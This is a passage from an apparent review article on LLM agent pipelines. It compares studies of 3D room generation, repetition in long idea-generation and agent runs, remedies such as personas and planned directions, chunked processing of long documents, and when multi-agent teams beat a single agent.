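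I-Design, which lists its furniture in one pass, beats SceneWeaver on the last four lines of the table, so building in steps with rendered feedback evidently doesn't guarantee a better room. SceneWeaver's collision rate is also much higher than the zero in its own tests, but the requests were different, and Pfaff and colleagues counted any overlap deeper than a millimetre.

The line for requested quantities comes closest to measuring surplus objects, since a room with three armchairs fails a request for exactly two. But a room with one armchair also fails, and the measure ignores extra objects that the request never mentioned. Pfaff and colleagues do not list repeated objects among the typical faults they found when reviewing their 210 scenes, which is mildly reassuring but does not show how often objects were repeated.

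Three of their ablations concern feedback and memory. Participants compared rooms from the full system with rooms from each reduced version.

| Version | Preferred the full system for realism | Objects | Cost per room | Time per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | – | 71.1 | $13.98 | 3 h 26 min |
| No critic | 51.8% | 54.0 | $4.24 | 1 h 40 min |
| No pictures | 61.5% | 69.7 | $9.62 | 2 h 10 min |
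| No memory of earlier rounds | 53.4% | 78.9 | $16.41 | 4 h 14 min |

Only the pictures made a statistically significant difference. Rooms made with the critic had more objects, but people could hardly tell them from rooms made without it, and the critic more than tripled the cost. Feedback may still be useful, because even without the critic the designer could render the room and run every physical check before finishing, and those checks may catch most of what a critic would have noticed.

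The version without memory gives the clearest evidence of repetition in either system, though the repetition is of attempts rather than furniture. Its designers and critics retried approaches that had already failed, which made the runs 17% more expensive and 23% slower. The average number of objects also rose, but it varied so much between rooms that the increase could easily be chance.

No SceneSmith ablation changes the order of the stages or has one agent write out the whole room at once, so the results can't show how much SceneSmith gains from working in steps.

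### SceneOrchestra: all the steps in advance

In *SceneOrchestra*, He, Yu and Zwicker (2026) argue that the hand-written rules SceneWeaver's planner uses to pick tools can lead to unnecessary steps and worse rooms, and that rendering and judging the room after every step takes time. They kept SceneWeaver's tools but trained a small model (4 billion parameters) to write the complete list of tool calls from the user's request.

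SceneOrchestra's training data came from running SceneWeaver several times on each request and scoring the runs for quality and speed. The model first learned to imitate good runs, then to prefer the better of two runs. In tests on ten room types, SceneOrchestra took 39.7 minutes per room, compared with 91.0 for SceneWeaver. It also got higher marks from GPT-4.1 on all four criteria, and 18 participants preferred its rooms in 77% of comparisons. SceneWeaver produced some strange results despite its per-step feedback, including a restaurant containing a toilet.

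However, SceneOrchestra learned from runs that had used feedback at every step, and its training score included the same kinds of marks as the final test. Comparing a model without this training in both roles is more informative. He and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two separate experiments. The models that planned in advance had examples of good plans in their prompts.

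| Planner | Chooses steps | Realism | Functionality | Layout | Completeness | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | in advance | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | one at a time | 8.8 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | in advance | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | one at a time | 8.9 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 103.5 |
| SceneOrchestra | in advance | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 39.7 |

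For both untrained models, choosing one step at a time clearly improved realism and functionality, barely changed layout and completeness, and took about twice as long. Training improved the results by more than the lack of feedback hurt them.

SceneOrchestra fixes the list of jobs in advance, but it still furnishes the room in steps, running each tool on the room as the previous one left it. Planning in advance introduces a new kind of error, in which the model sometimes miswrites a tool's name, such as "addCrowd" for "add crowd", and the system can't run that step. He et al. suggest checking the plan before running it and generating it again if a name is wrong.

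### SceneMosaic: a complete layout, then repairs

In *SceneMosaic*, Ran, Mo and colleagues (2026) start from a picture of the finished room, which an image model can draw from the user's request. Another model reconstructs each object in 3D and estimates its position. They reason that pictures already contain realistic arrangements, so agents don't need hours to work one out. But reconstructing rooms directly from pictures is imprecise, and about 20% of the objects in those rooms collided.

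Each repair covers one small part of the room, such as a desk and the things on it. A physics program first removes overlaps and lets objects settle. A critic then suggests changes and another agent makes them, using flat views in which objects only slide and turn. The agents keep a summary of earlier suggestions so they can detect when they are moving an object back and forth.

On 100 requests, SceneMosaic had no collisions and took 0.14 hours (about eight minutes) per room. Ran and colleagues report 3.43 hours per room for SceneSmith, which positioned and oriented objects about as sensibly. In a study with 48 participants, SceneMosaic scored 4.33 out of 5 for sensible arrangement and SceneSmith scored 4.01, but the study used only three rooms from each system.

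The 24-fold speed-up calls for some caution. The 3.43 hours matches the 3 hours 26 minutes that Pfaff and colleagues reported for a larger set of requests, with 25 rooms in progress at once on eight graphics processors. They warned against treating that figure as the best possible time for a single room. Ran and colleagues say they ran their comparisons on one processor, so the match may be a coincidence, or they may have reused the published figure.

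Their ablations are useful because they compare versions of the same pipeline. When they built the scene from text, one object at a time, instead of starting from a picture, the time rose from 8 minutes to 75 and the position score fell from 84.3 to 80.7. This suggests that it helps to start with a complete draft, although the change also removed the information in the picture.

In another pair of versions, which used ordinary 3D views, repairing the room in small parts instead of all at once raised the position score from 72.3 to 78.1 and cut the share of objects in collision from 12.1% to 2.6%. This fits the suspicion of I-Design's developers that agents lose track of a scene as the number of objects grows, and suggests that dividing up the scene helps even when the agents have pictures.

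### Better methods or better models?

I-Design ran on GPT-4 and SceneSmith on GPT-5.2, so some of the progress since 2024 may come from the models. Pfaff and colleagues tested this by running Holodeck and HSM, another system that places furniture before small objects, on GPT-5.2 with their prompts unchanged. HSM went from 22.7 objects per room to 31.2, but the share of objects in collision rose from 21% to 32%. Holodeck improved on some measures and got worse on others. When GPT-5.5 replaced the original planner in SceneWeaver's loop, the scores changed by no more than 0.2 points. A newer model alone therefore did little for these older pipelines, perhaps because their prompts and tools suited older models.

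None of these studies made the same swap in I-Design or tried its abandoned incremental version again with pictures, so the cause of its repeated furniture is still unknown. SceneSmith shows that agents can build a room of seventy objects in steps when they have pictures, exact positions and narrow jobs. However, SceneMosaic's results suggest that drafting the complete room and then making local repairs can be just as good and much faster.

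## Repetition in long runs: lists of ideas and a video game

I-Design reports repeated furniture but does not count it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) counts repetition in a simpler task, listing research ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct.

### 4,000 ideas, 200 of them distinct

Si and colleagues wanted to compare ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) with those of human experts. They expected only a small fraction of the model's ideas to be good, so they planned to generate many and rank them. All the topics concerned new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or get better code.

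Each idea was a short outline with a title, a problem, a method and a plan for an experiment. The prompt contained six sample ideas and the titles of all the ideas so far, with an instruction to avoid repeating those titles. Half of the time, it also contained the titles and abstracts of ten papers, picked at random from the twenty most relevant papers to make the output more varied.

To find duplicates, a small language model converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is close to 1 when two texts are nearly the same. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. Si and colleagues chose that threshold after reading pairs of ideas.

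About 5% of the ideas passed. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, until further calls produced almost nothing but duplicates.

The figure of 200 depends on the threshold. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both break a question into nested parts and ask the model how confident it is about each. Their similarity score was 0.81, so the later one was counted as a duplicate. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" scored 0.77, just under the threshold, although both have the model consider several answers at once and derive its uncertainty from how they differ. Many readers would call that a repeat too, which would make 200 too high. But the scores may be inflated, because all the outlines followed one template and embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning.

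Despite the duplicates, expert reviewers rated the model's top-ranked ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. A run that is 95% repeats can evidently still be useful if a program removes them, but the pipeline has to generate twenty ideas for every one it keeps.

### How quickly a run uses up its ideas

Suppose a model has N possible ideas, all equally likely, and each call draws one without any memory of the other calls. The chance that a single call misses a particular idea is 1 − 1/N, so the chance that n calls all miss it is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct ideas after n calls is therefore

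$$D(n) = N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^n\right).$$

With N = 200, the first 100 calls give about 79 distinct ideas, 200 calls give 127, and 1,000 calls give 199. If the run continues to 4,000 calls, the last 3,000 add about one idea in total.

Real models give some answers far more often than others, so repetition starts earlier. Suppose 20 of the 200 ideas come up in 80% of the calls, and the other 180 share the remaining 20%.

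| Calls | Distinct ideas, all equally likely | Distinct ideas, 20 favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 39 |
| 200 | 127 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 141 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 198 |

The chance of at least one repeat passes 50% by the 17th call when all ideas are equally likely, and by the 7th when some are favourites. The totals after 4,000 calls are almost identical, so you can't tell from a final count, like the one by Si and colleagues, how soon the repeats began. The share of new ideas in the latest batch is more useful to a developer deciding when to stop. Once it drops to 5%, each further new idea takes about twenty calls.

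Both columns assume that the calls have no memory. A model that could see a list of its past ideas and never repeated one would give 200 different ideas in 200 calls, unless it ran out first. Si and colleagues supplied such a list and still got about 3,800 duplicates per topic. The model may have made little use of the list, or it may have run out of ideas that were different enough. The list may also have been inadequate because it contained only titles. The model could obey an instruction not to repeat titles and still repeat an idea under a new title, such as "Semantic Fractal Decomposition". The paper does not include a run without the list, which would have shown how much the list helped.

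### An agent with its history in view

An agent that acts in a game or on a computer usually has a fuller record, because its context contains its actions and what happened after each one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of models, includes an observation about such an agent playing the video game Pokémon Blue.

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints the report's description of the setup. The agent received a screenshot and some data from the game's memory, and its outputs became button presses. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the actions that had accumulated in the context. Every 1,000 turns, the system compressed the summaries again. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play, pointing out hallucinations among other things. The main agent had instructions to explore.

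According to *Gemini 2.5*, once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. The report calls this anecdotal and gives no count of repeated actions or comparison with the same agent on a shorter context. Counting would have been difficult because a player has to walk down the same corridor many times and fight many similar battles. Still, the observation conflicts with the simple model above, in which a visible history should reduce repetition.

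Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured this kind of repetition in newer models. They count a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. This rule avoids the corridor problem, because a repeated action that produces something new doesn't count. In one of their examples, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets a location, but doesn't mark the server as visited, so its next search returns the same location.

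Most of their tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from a collection called CodeGym. The table gives the share of runs with at least one loop.

| What the agent had in its context | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summary of older steps, once the history passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| The same, with a limit of 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Summaries that keep an explicit record of past actions | 52.0% to 62.7% |

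To find out why summaries made loops more common, Chen and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 300 histories, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and one without them. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the call and result were included and in 48.8% when they were left out. Nothing else differed between the versions, so this is good evidence that including them prevents immediate repeats.

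Over a whole run, though, agents can repeat themselves even when they have the record. With the full history, 29% of runs contained a loop. With summaries, a quarter of runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the context. Adding a ledger of tried actions to the summary hardly helped, which suggests that pasting a list of past suggestions into the prompt may not cure repetition either.

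These results don't confirm the Pokémon observation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents looped less when they had more history, whereas the Pokémon agent seemed to repeat itself more as its context grew. Both could be true if history helps until it becomes very long, but the tests can't show whether it does because the CodeGym histories were far shorter than 100,000 tokens.

Larger models have the problem too. With full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest loops of the three Gemini models tested, but its loop rate was 2.9 times as high with summaries. Some of that increase may come from the choice of runs, because only runs long enough to need a summary were counted as summarized, and longer runs have more chances to loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs with a loop and 12% of the runs without one. A hard task can lead to both loops and failure, so this gap doesn't show that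 loops cause failure.

A fault in the software around the model can have the same effect. *T1* (2026), a study of agents trained to use the command line, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of mismatched length settings, so the system used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated work they had completed, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. *T1* advises against penalizing long runs in response, because that would not fix the missing memory.

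### Blocking repeats and training against them

A program can block exact repeats of earlier tool calls and return the old result instead. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Its success rate barely changed, at 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it. Blocking avoids running the tool again, but it doesn't give the agent a better idea of what to do next.

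Training the model on its own loops worked much better. The training data paired the repeated call from each looping run with the first later call that differed from it and wasn't a loop. Training then made the model more likely to choose the later call in the situation where it had repeated itself. This requires no human labels and no knowledge of whether the run succeeded. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7.

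However, the small model's success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so loops seem to have been mostly wasted effort and not the main reason it failed. The larger Qwen3-32B improved more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

### Varied personas and short drafts

Most people who build pipelines can't retrain the model. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, is the easiest thing to try, but it does little to reduce repetition, so they have to change what goes into the prompts. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for 990 ideas for fitness products. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of distinct kinds of product from 89 to 97. At 2.0, much of the output was garbled.

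The model produced the 990 ideas in 99 separate sessions of ten, giving one idea per call with the session's earlier ideas in view. Deng and colleagues also had 99 people do the same task. A model then labelled every idea by its health goal, the psychological need it served and the form of the product. One combination of labels would be endurance, making exercise fun and a smart jump rope. Counting combinations partly avoids a problem with embeddings, which gave a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope a similarity of 0.71 because their descriptions shared features such as sensors and an app. But two different products can have the same labels, so the count measures variety rather than exact repeats.

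Deng and colleagues distinguish two ways ideas become alike. Separate sessions start from the same place, and each session then stays close to its early ideas. They tried a different remedy for each problem.

To vary the starting points, they gave each session a persona from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also tried personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, which usually produced less variety. To keep a session from settling into one theme, they had the model write ten short idea summaries and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before expanding them into full ideas. The table shows how many of the 810 possible combinations each method produced. The 99 people produced 208.

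| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Short drafts, then made distinct | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas and short drafts | 264 | 263 | 274 |

Both remedies helped every model, and together they beat the human group. Newer models still have the problem when given plain requests. Without a persona, ten fresh sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol start with nearly the same product. Deng and colleagues counted the labels covered by the first ideas from random groups of ten sessions. Ten identical ideas would cover three labels, one of each type. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered 4.2 on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o's and 14.3 for people's.

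Within a session, a persona makes later ideas less varied. With GPT-4o, each further idea added about 1.02 new labels under the plain request but only 0.88 with an ordinary persona, because the persona stays in the context and keeps pulling ideas towards the same concerns. Short drafts raised the figure to 1.35, and short drafts combined with a persona gave 1.07. A pipeline that needs many ideas should therefore start many short sessions with different personas instead of running one persona for a long time.

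Some of the gain from short drafts may come from producing all ten ideas at once, since the plain request produced them one by one. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with drafting one idea at a time, drafting still helped, but it added less on top of the personas than before. This fits with I-Design, where listing everything together reduced repeats, although Deng's test was about fitness products.

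Deng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the ideas, so we don't know how much quality was lost, if any. A persona can easily make an idea different without making it more useful to the product's buyers.

### Random words

Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, tested a simpler method, putting an unrelated word or sentence before the question. They asked four older models 100 questions of the form "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times each. That gives 1,000 answers per question, and the table shows how many were distinct for the median question.

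| Model | Plain question | With a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the 4,000 research ideas, gave almost the same ten names every time, and adding a random word to its prompt barely changed that. The random word increased variety much more for Gemma, by far the smallest of the four models, but adding more words made no significant difference. Meaningless strings of letters reportedly worked as well as real words, although the published figures for the two are identical in every cell, which may be a copying error.

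Agrawal and Goyal noticed no drop in answer quality but did not test it systematically. Their second set of questions, which asked for items in some order such as popularity, needed such a test. For example, "Name 10 largest African countries by area" has only ten correct answers, so any additional answer is a mistake, yet the measure counts it as an improvement in variety.

### Coordinating parallel generators

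Calls that run in parallel have no access to each other's ideas. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) compared ways of making the ideas from such calls differ. It used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on twelve tasks, including very short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe. Each method had to produce 150 ideas per task.

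The simplest method adds a sentence to the prompt asking for a response that stands out from others the model might give. In a second method, a single planning call proposes five broad directions, and each direction then gets 30 of the 150 calls. For questions about street lamps, the directions might be cost, safety, wildlife, maintenance and purchasing. A third method generates all 150 ideas and then runs each call again, showing it its own first idea and two others to avoid.

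The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. All three versions include an instruction to be different. Variety is the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

| Method | Gain in variety over a plain request | Tokens, compared with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a response that stands out | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| Five planned directions | 0.17 | 1.6 times |
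| Seeing two other ideas, then rewriting | 0.17 | 3.7 times |

Planning directions gave as much variety as showing the calls each other's ideas, using less than half the tokens. With the other two models, planning gave slightly more variety. Ibrahim and colleagues also divided the ideas for each task into regions of similar meaning and measured how evenly a set of ideas covered them. On average, about seven ideas from the planned directions covered the regions as evenly as all 150 from the plain request.

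Showing each call other ideas worked best for avoiding near-duplicates, as measured by the distance from each idea to its closest neighbour. But the choice of ideas matters. When every call was given the same three examples to avoid, the final set covered fewer regions than with planned directions, presumably because many calls moved away from those examples and ended up in the same new place. A long-running pipeline that shows every agent the same list of past suggestions could have the same problem.

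This is the only one of the prompting studies that measured quality. Asking for a response that stands out raised the scores of all three models by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. Planned directions also raised quality when combined with that request, but without it they gave no reliable improvement on the stories and unusual uses. The scores came from programs that rate creativity, so they are little evidence of whether an idea is practical. For slogans, the program measured how rarely a phrase recurred in the other slogans, so the quality score is nearly a second measure of variety. Ibrahim and colleagues reached much the same conclusions when they left the slogans out.

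No one has tried any of these remedies on a run as long as the one by Si and colleagues, and planning alone would not prevent repeats at that length. Suppose each of five directions contained 200 equally likely ideas, with no overlap. By the formula above, 4,000 calls would give about 982 distinct ideas instead of 200, but about three quarters of the calls would still produce repeats. A pipeline of that size would need to add directions during the run, and would need a rule for dropping a direction when it stopped producing new ideas.

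## Long documents: when splitting the input helps

The agents that furnish rooms and list ideas divide up their output, but with a long document the input needs dividing. The text may not fit into the model's context, or it may fit but context rot makes the model less accurate. The usual pipeline cuts the text into chunks, has a separate agent read each one, and passes their outputs to an agent that merges them.

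### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to summarize whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their GPT-3-family models had a context of only 2,048 tokens. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. Reaching a single summary of the book usually took three rounds of merging. Each call also included summaries of earlier parts of the book as background.

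Splitting also made it practical to collect human feedback. The researchers trained the model on summaries that people had written and on people's choices between pairs of summaries. A person needed more than 13 hours to read and summarize a whole book, over fifty times as long as one of the small tasks took.

The system summarized 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. People who had read the books rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

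Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any single step, because errors at each level carried over into the levels above. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters and their actions. The model also left out details because no single passage made them look important. For example, growing resentment may be the theme of a book even though each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

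A later step can't repair such losses because it receives only the summaries. The human trainers didn't catch them either, because they judged each summary against the text the model had received, not against the book. A summary that repeated a false detail from the level below therefore counted as accurate.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a question about the book to the prompt at every step of the tree. They judged that the final output answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Including the question evidently helps an agent keep more of the relevant information in its notes, but the whole tree has to run again for each question.

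### Three sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a framework for deciding when chunks are worth the losses. They distinguish three sources of error:

- Task noise comes from dependence between chunks. The misread proposal is an example, since the passage alone didn't contain the answer.
- Model noise is context rot, so it grows with the length of the input.
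- Aggregator noise comes from faulty merging, such as combining two correct summaries into one that swaps the characters' names.

To define these exactly, let S be a score between 0 and 1, and let y\* be the correct answer. Let a\* be the best notes that the reading agents could write in the format they have to use, and â the notes they actually write. Let h\* be the best possible merging step and h the actual one. The share of the ideal score that the pipeline achieves is then

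$$\rho = \frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(y^*)} = \underbrace{\frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)}}_{\text{task}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))}}_{\text{aggregator}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(h(a^*))}}_{\text{model}}.$$

The middle terms cancel, so this is true by definition. If the three ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the pipeline achieves 0.684 of the ideal score. Xu and colleagues define the loss as L = −ln ρ, which turns the product into a sum. Chunking beats a single call on an input of length T when

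$$L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{agg}} + L_{\text{model}} < L_{\text{single}}(T).$$

Their main proposition gives conditions under which this must eventually happen. The single model's loss must grow faster than in proportion to the length, so that L(T)/T rises without limit. Chunks must have a fixed size, and each must add no more than a constant amount of loss, including the loss from merging. The pipeline's loss then grows at most in proportion to the length, so beyond some length it is always lower than the single model's, even if the pipeline's agents use a weaker model.

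In this invented example, n is the input's length in chunks of 16,000 tokens. A strong model reading everything has a loss of 0.02n², while a pipeline of weaker models has a loss of 0.10 + 0.05n. The table shows the share of the ideal score that each achieves.

| Tokens | Strong model, one call | Weaker model, chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 98% | 86% |
| 32,000 | 92% | 82% |
| 64,000 | 73% | 74% |
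| 128,000 | 28% | 61% |
| 256,000 | 1% | 41% |

The two perform equally well at about 61,000 tokens. Beyond that, the pipeline does better, but it also keeps getting worse as the input grows. It loses a constant fraction per chunk, so the pⁿ formula applies again, with p ≈ 0.95.

The proposition depends heavily on its first assumption, which held for some models and not for others. In one test, Xu and colleagues asked models to look up a value in a long list. When the list grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 86% to 60% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 91% to 15%. Their losses grew about 3-fold and 20-fold, while the length only doubled. GPT-4o got everything right at every length, so splitting the list could not have improved its accuracy.

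### Where chunks helped and where they failed

The main experiments used six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens and seven chunk sizes from 1,000 to 64,000. The reading agents and the merging agent always ran on the same model, and a planning agent wrote their prompts. For two of the models, the table compares the scores from one call with those from the best chunk size. The scores are accuracy, except for free-form questions and summaries, where they measure overlap with reference texts.

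| Task | GPT-4o-mini, one call | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama 70B, one call | Llama 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Finding the k-th smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Free-form questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarizing | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
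| Naming a masked speaker in a dialogue | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The number task is the clearest case of a weaker model with chunks beating a stronger one without them. GPT-4o scored 0.33 when it read the whole list. Llama scored 0.09 in one call, but 0.57 with chunks of 16,000 tokens.

Llama's 0.57 is also close to its score on a single list of 16,000 tokens (0.55). If the pipeline needed all eight chunks to be right, and each was right independently with probability 0.55, it would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.55⁸). But a mistake in one chunk often does no harm, because most chunks don't contain the number in question. The proposition's constant loss per chunk is therefore too pessimistic for tasks like this.

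The number task also shows why the agents need suitable instructions. Suppose the question is which number is second smallest, and three agents receive these chunks:

| Chunk | Its second smallest | Its two smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 41, 7, 88, 30 | 30 | 7, 30 |
| 12, 9, 64, 55 | 12 | 9, 12 |
| 3, 5, 71, 26 | 5 | 3, 5 |

How well a task divides depends both on the task and on what the agents may return. If each agent answers the original question for its own chunk, the merging agent receives 30, 12 and 5, and picks 12. The correct answer is 5, which the merging agent can find only if each agent returns its two smallest numbers. The planning agent changed the prompts to ask for these, which gave better results than passing on the original question. Xu and colleagues count the improvement as a reduction in aggregator noise. By their own definitions, at least part of it should count as a reduction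 in task noise, because no merging step could recover the 3 from 30, 12 and 5.

A planner can also write bad instructions. In the published example for a multiple-choice question, it tells each reading agent to focus on one of the four answers but doesn't say which one.

Splitting the script did not help with naming the masked speaker, because the clues lie in the characters' interactions across the whole script. Llama scored 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens. Its score rose with chunk size, reaching 0.17 at 64,000 tokens, almost the same as in a single call. The single call was also usually wrong, so the task was too hard for these models whether or not the script was split. Overlapping neighbouring 16,000-token chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference on this task, and it lowered Llama's score on free-form questions from 0.63 to 0.54.

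Chunk size also mattered on other tasks. On free-form questions, splitting the input made Llama more accurate than a single call only when the chunks were 16,000 tokens. Chunks of 8,000 tokens matched the single call and the other five sizes did worse, so a developer who picked a size without testing would probably have lost accuracy. Trying each size on five documents was enough to find the best one.

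The comparison favours chunks in two ways. The table gives the best of seven results for chunks, and the planner revised the pipeline's prompts after seeing mistakes on validation examples, whereas Xu and colleagues describe no such revision for the single call. The models date from 2024. Current models can take in about eight times as much text as the longest input here, so the length at which splitting starts to help has probably increased.

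### When the parts depend on each other

An agent can read one chunk of a report without waiting for the others. In many tasks, though, a later step needs the result of an earlier one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on both sorts of task:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
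- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message each other.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more. They ran each model in five arrangements on each of its benchmarks, which makes 260 configurations. All used the same tools and task prompts. The table gives average success rates.

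| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Only financial analysis gained much from using several agents. One agent could read news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these searches one at a time and didn't get far enough with any of them. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%).

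Every kind of team did worse at crafting, where each action depends on the state left by the previous one. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because a lookup takes one step and every agent could see the inventory. The extra messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

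Kim and colleagues used the tokens in agents' logs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. They report this as growth in errors, which was 17.2-fold with independent agents, 7.8-fold in decentralized teams, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These figures don't count wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often.

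Checking by an orchestrator still seems to have helped with some errors. Agents overlooked a fact already established in the run in 8.3% of cases in centralized teams, compared with 24.1% with independent agents. However, the independent setup did not compare the agents' answers, by voting or otherwise, so it is a weak example of what parallel agents can do.

The study also suggests a rule, which is to stop adding agents once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The evidence is mixed. The rule comes from a statistical model in which teams help less as the single agent's score rises. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, that relationship was no longer statistically significant. They say the rule held up, but the result that held up was a different one, that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The rule did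 fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software issues and command-line tasks. Office tasks were an exception, because decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already scored 63%.

Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. In the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for building web applications, where tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use continued to rise with larger teams.

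### The case for a single agent

A fair comparison has to give the single agent as much computation as the team. Kim and colleagues say they matched the number of reasoning tokens, but their other figures don't quite fit this. They report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid teams, although the two had nearly the same success rate, so hybrid teams must have used about five times as many tokens. The match may have left out some of the tokens agents spent on messages, in which case part of the gain in financial analysis could come from extra computation.

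Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should win at an equal budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the message that one agent in a team writes from C for the next. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The single agent could always write the same message and then do whatever the next agent would have done with it, so the best possible single agent is at least as good as the team.

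The argument has two limits. First, real models don't use everything in their context perfectly, as the drop in accuracy on long lists shows. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and expect teams to catch up when the context is hard to use. Second, the inequality applies only when everything in the message comes from C. In financial analysis, agents fetch new documents as they work, so a team can find information that the single agent never had.

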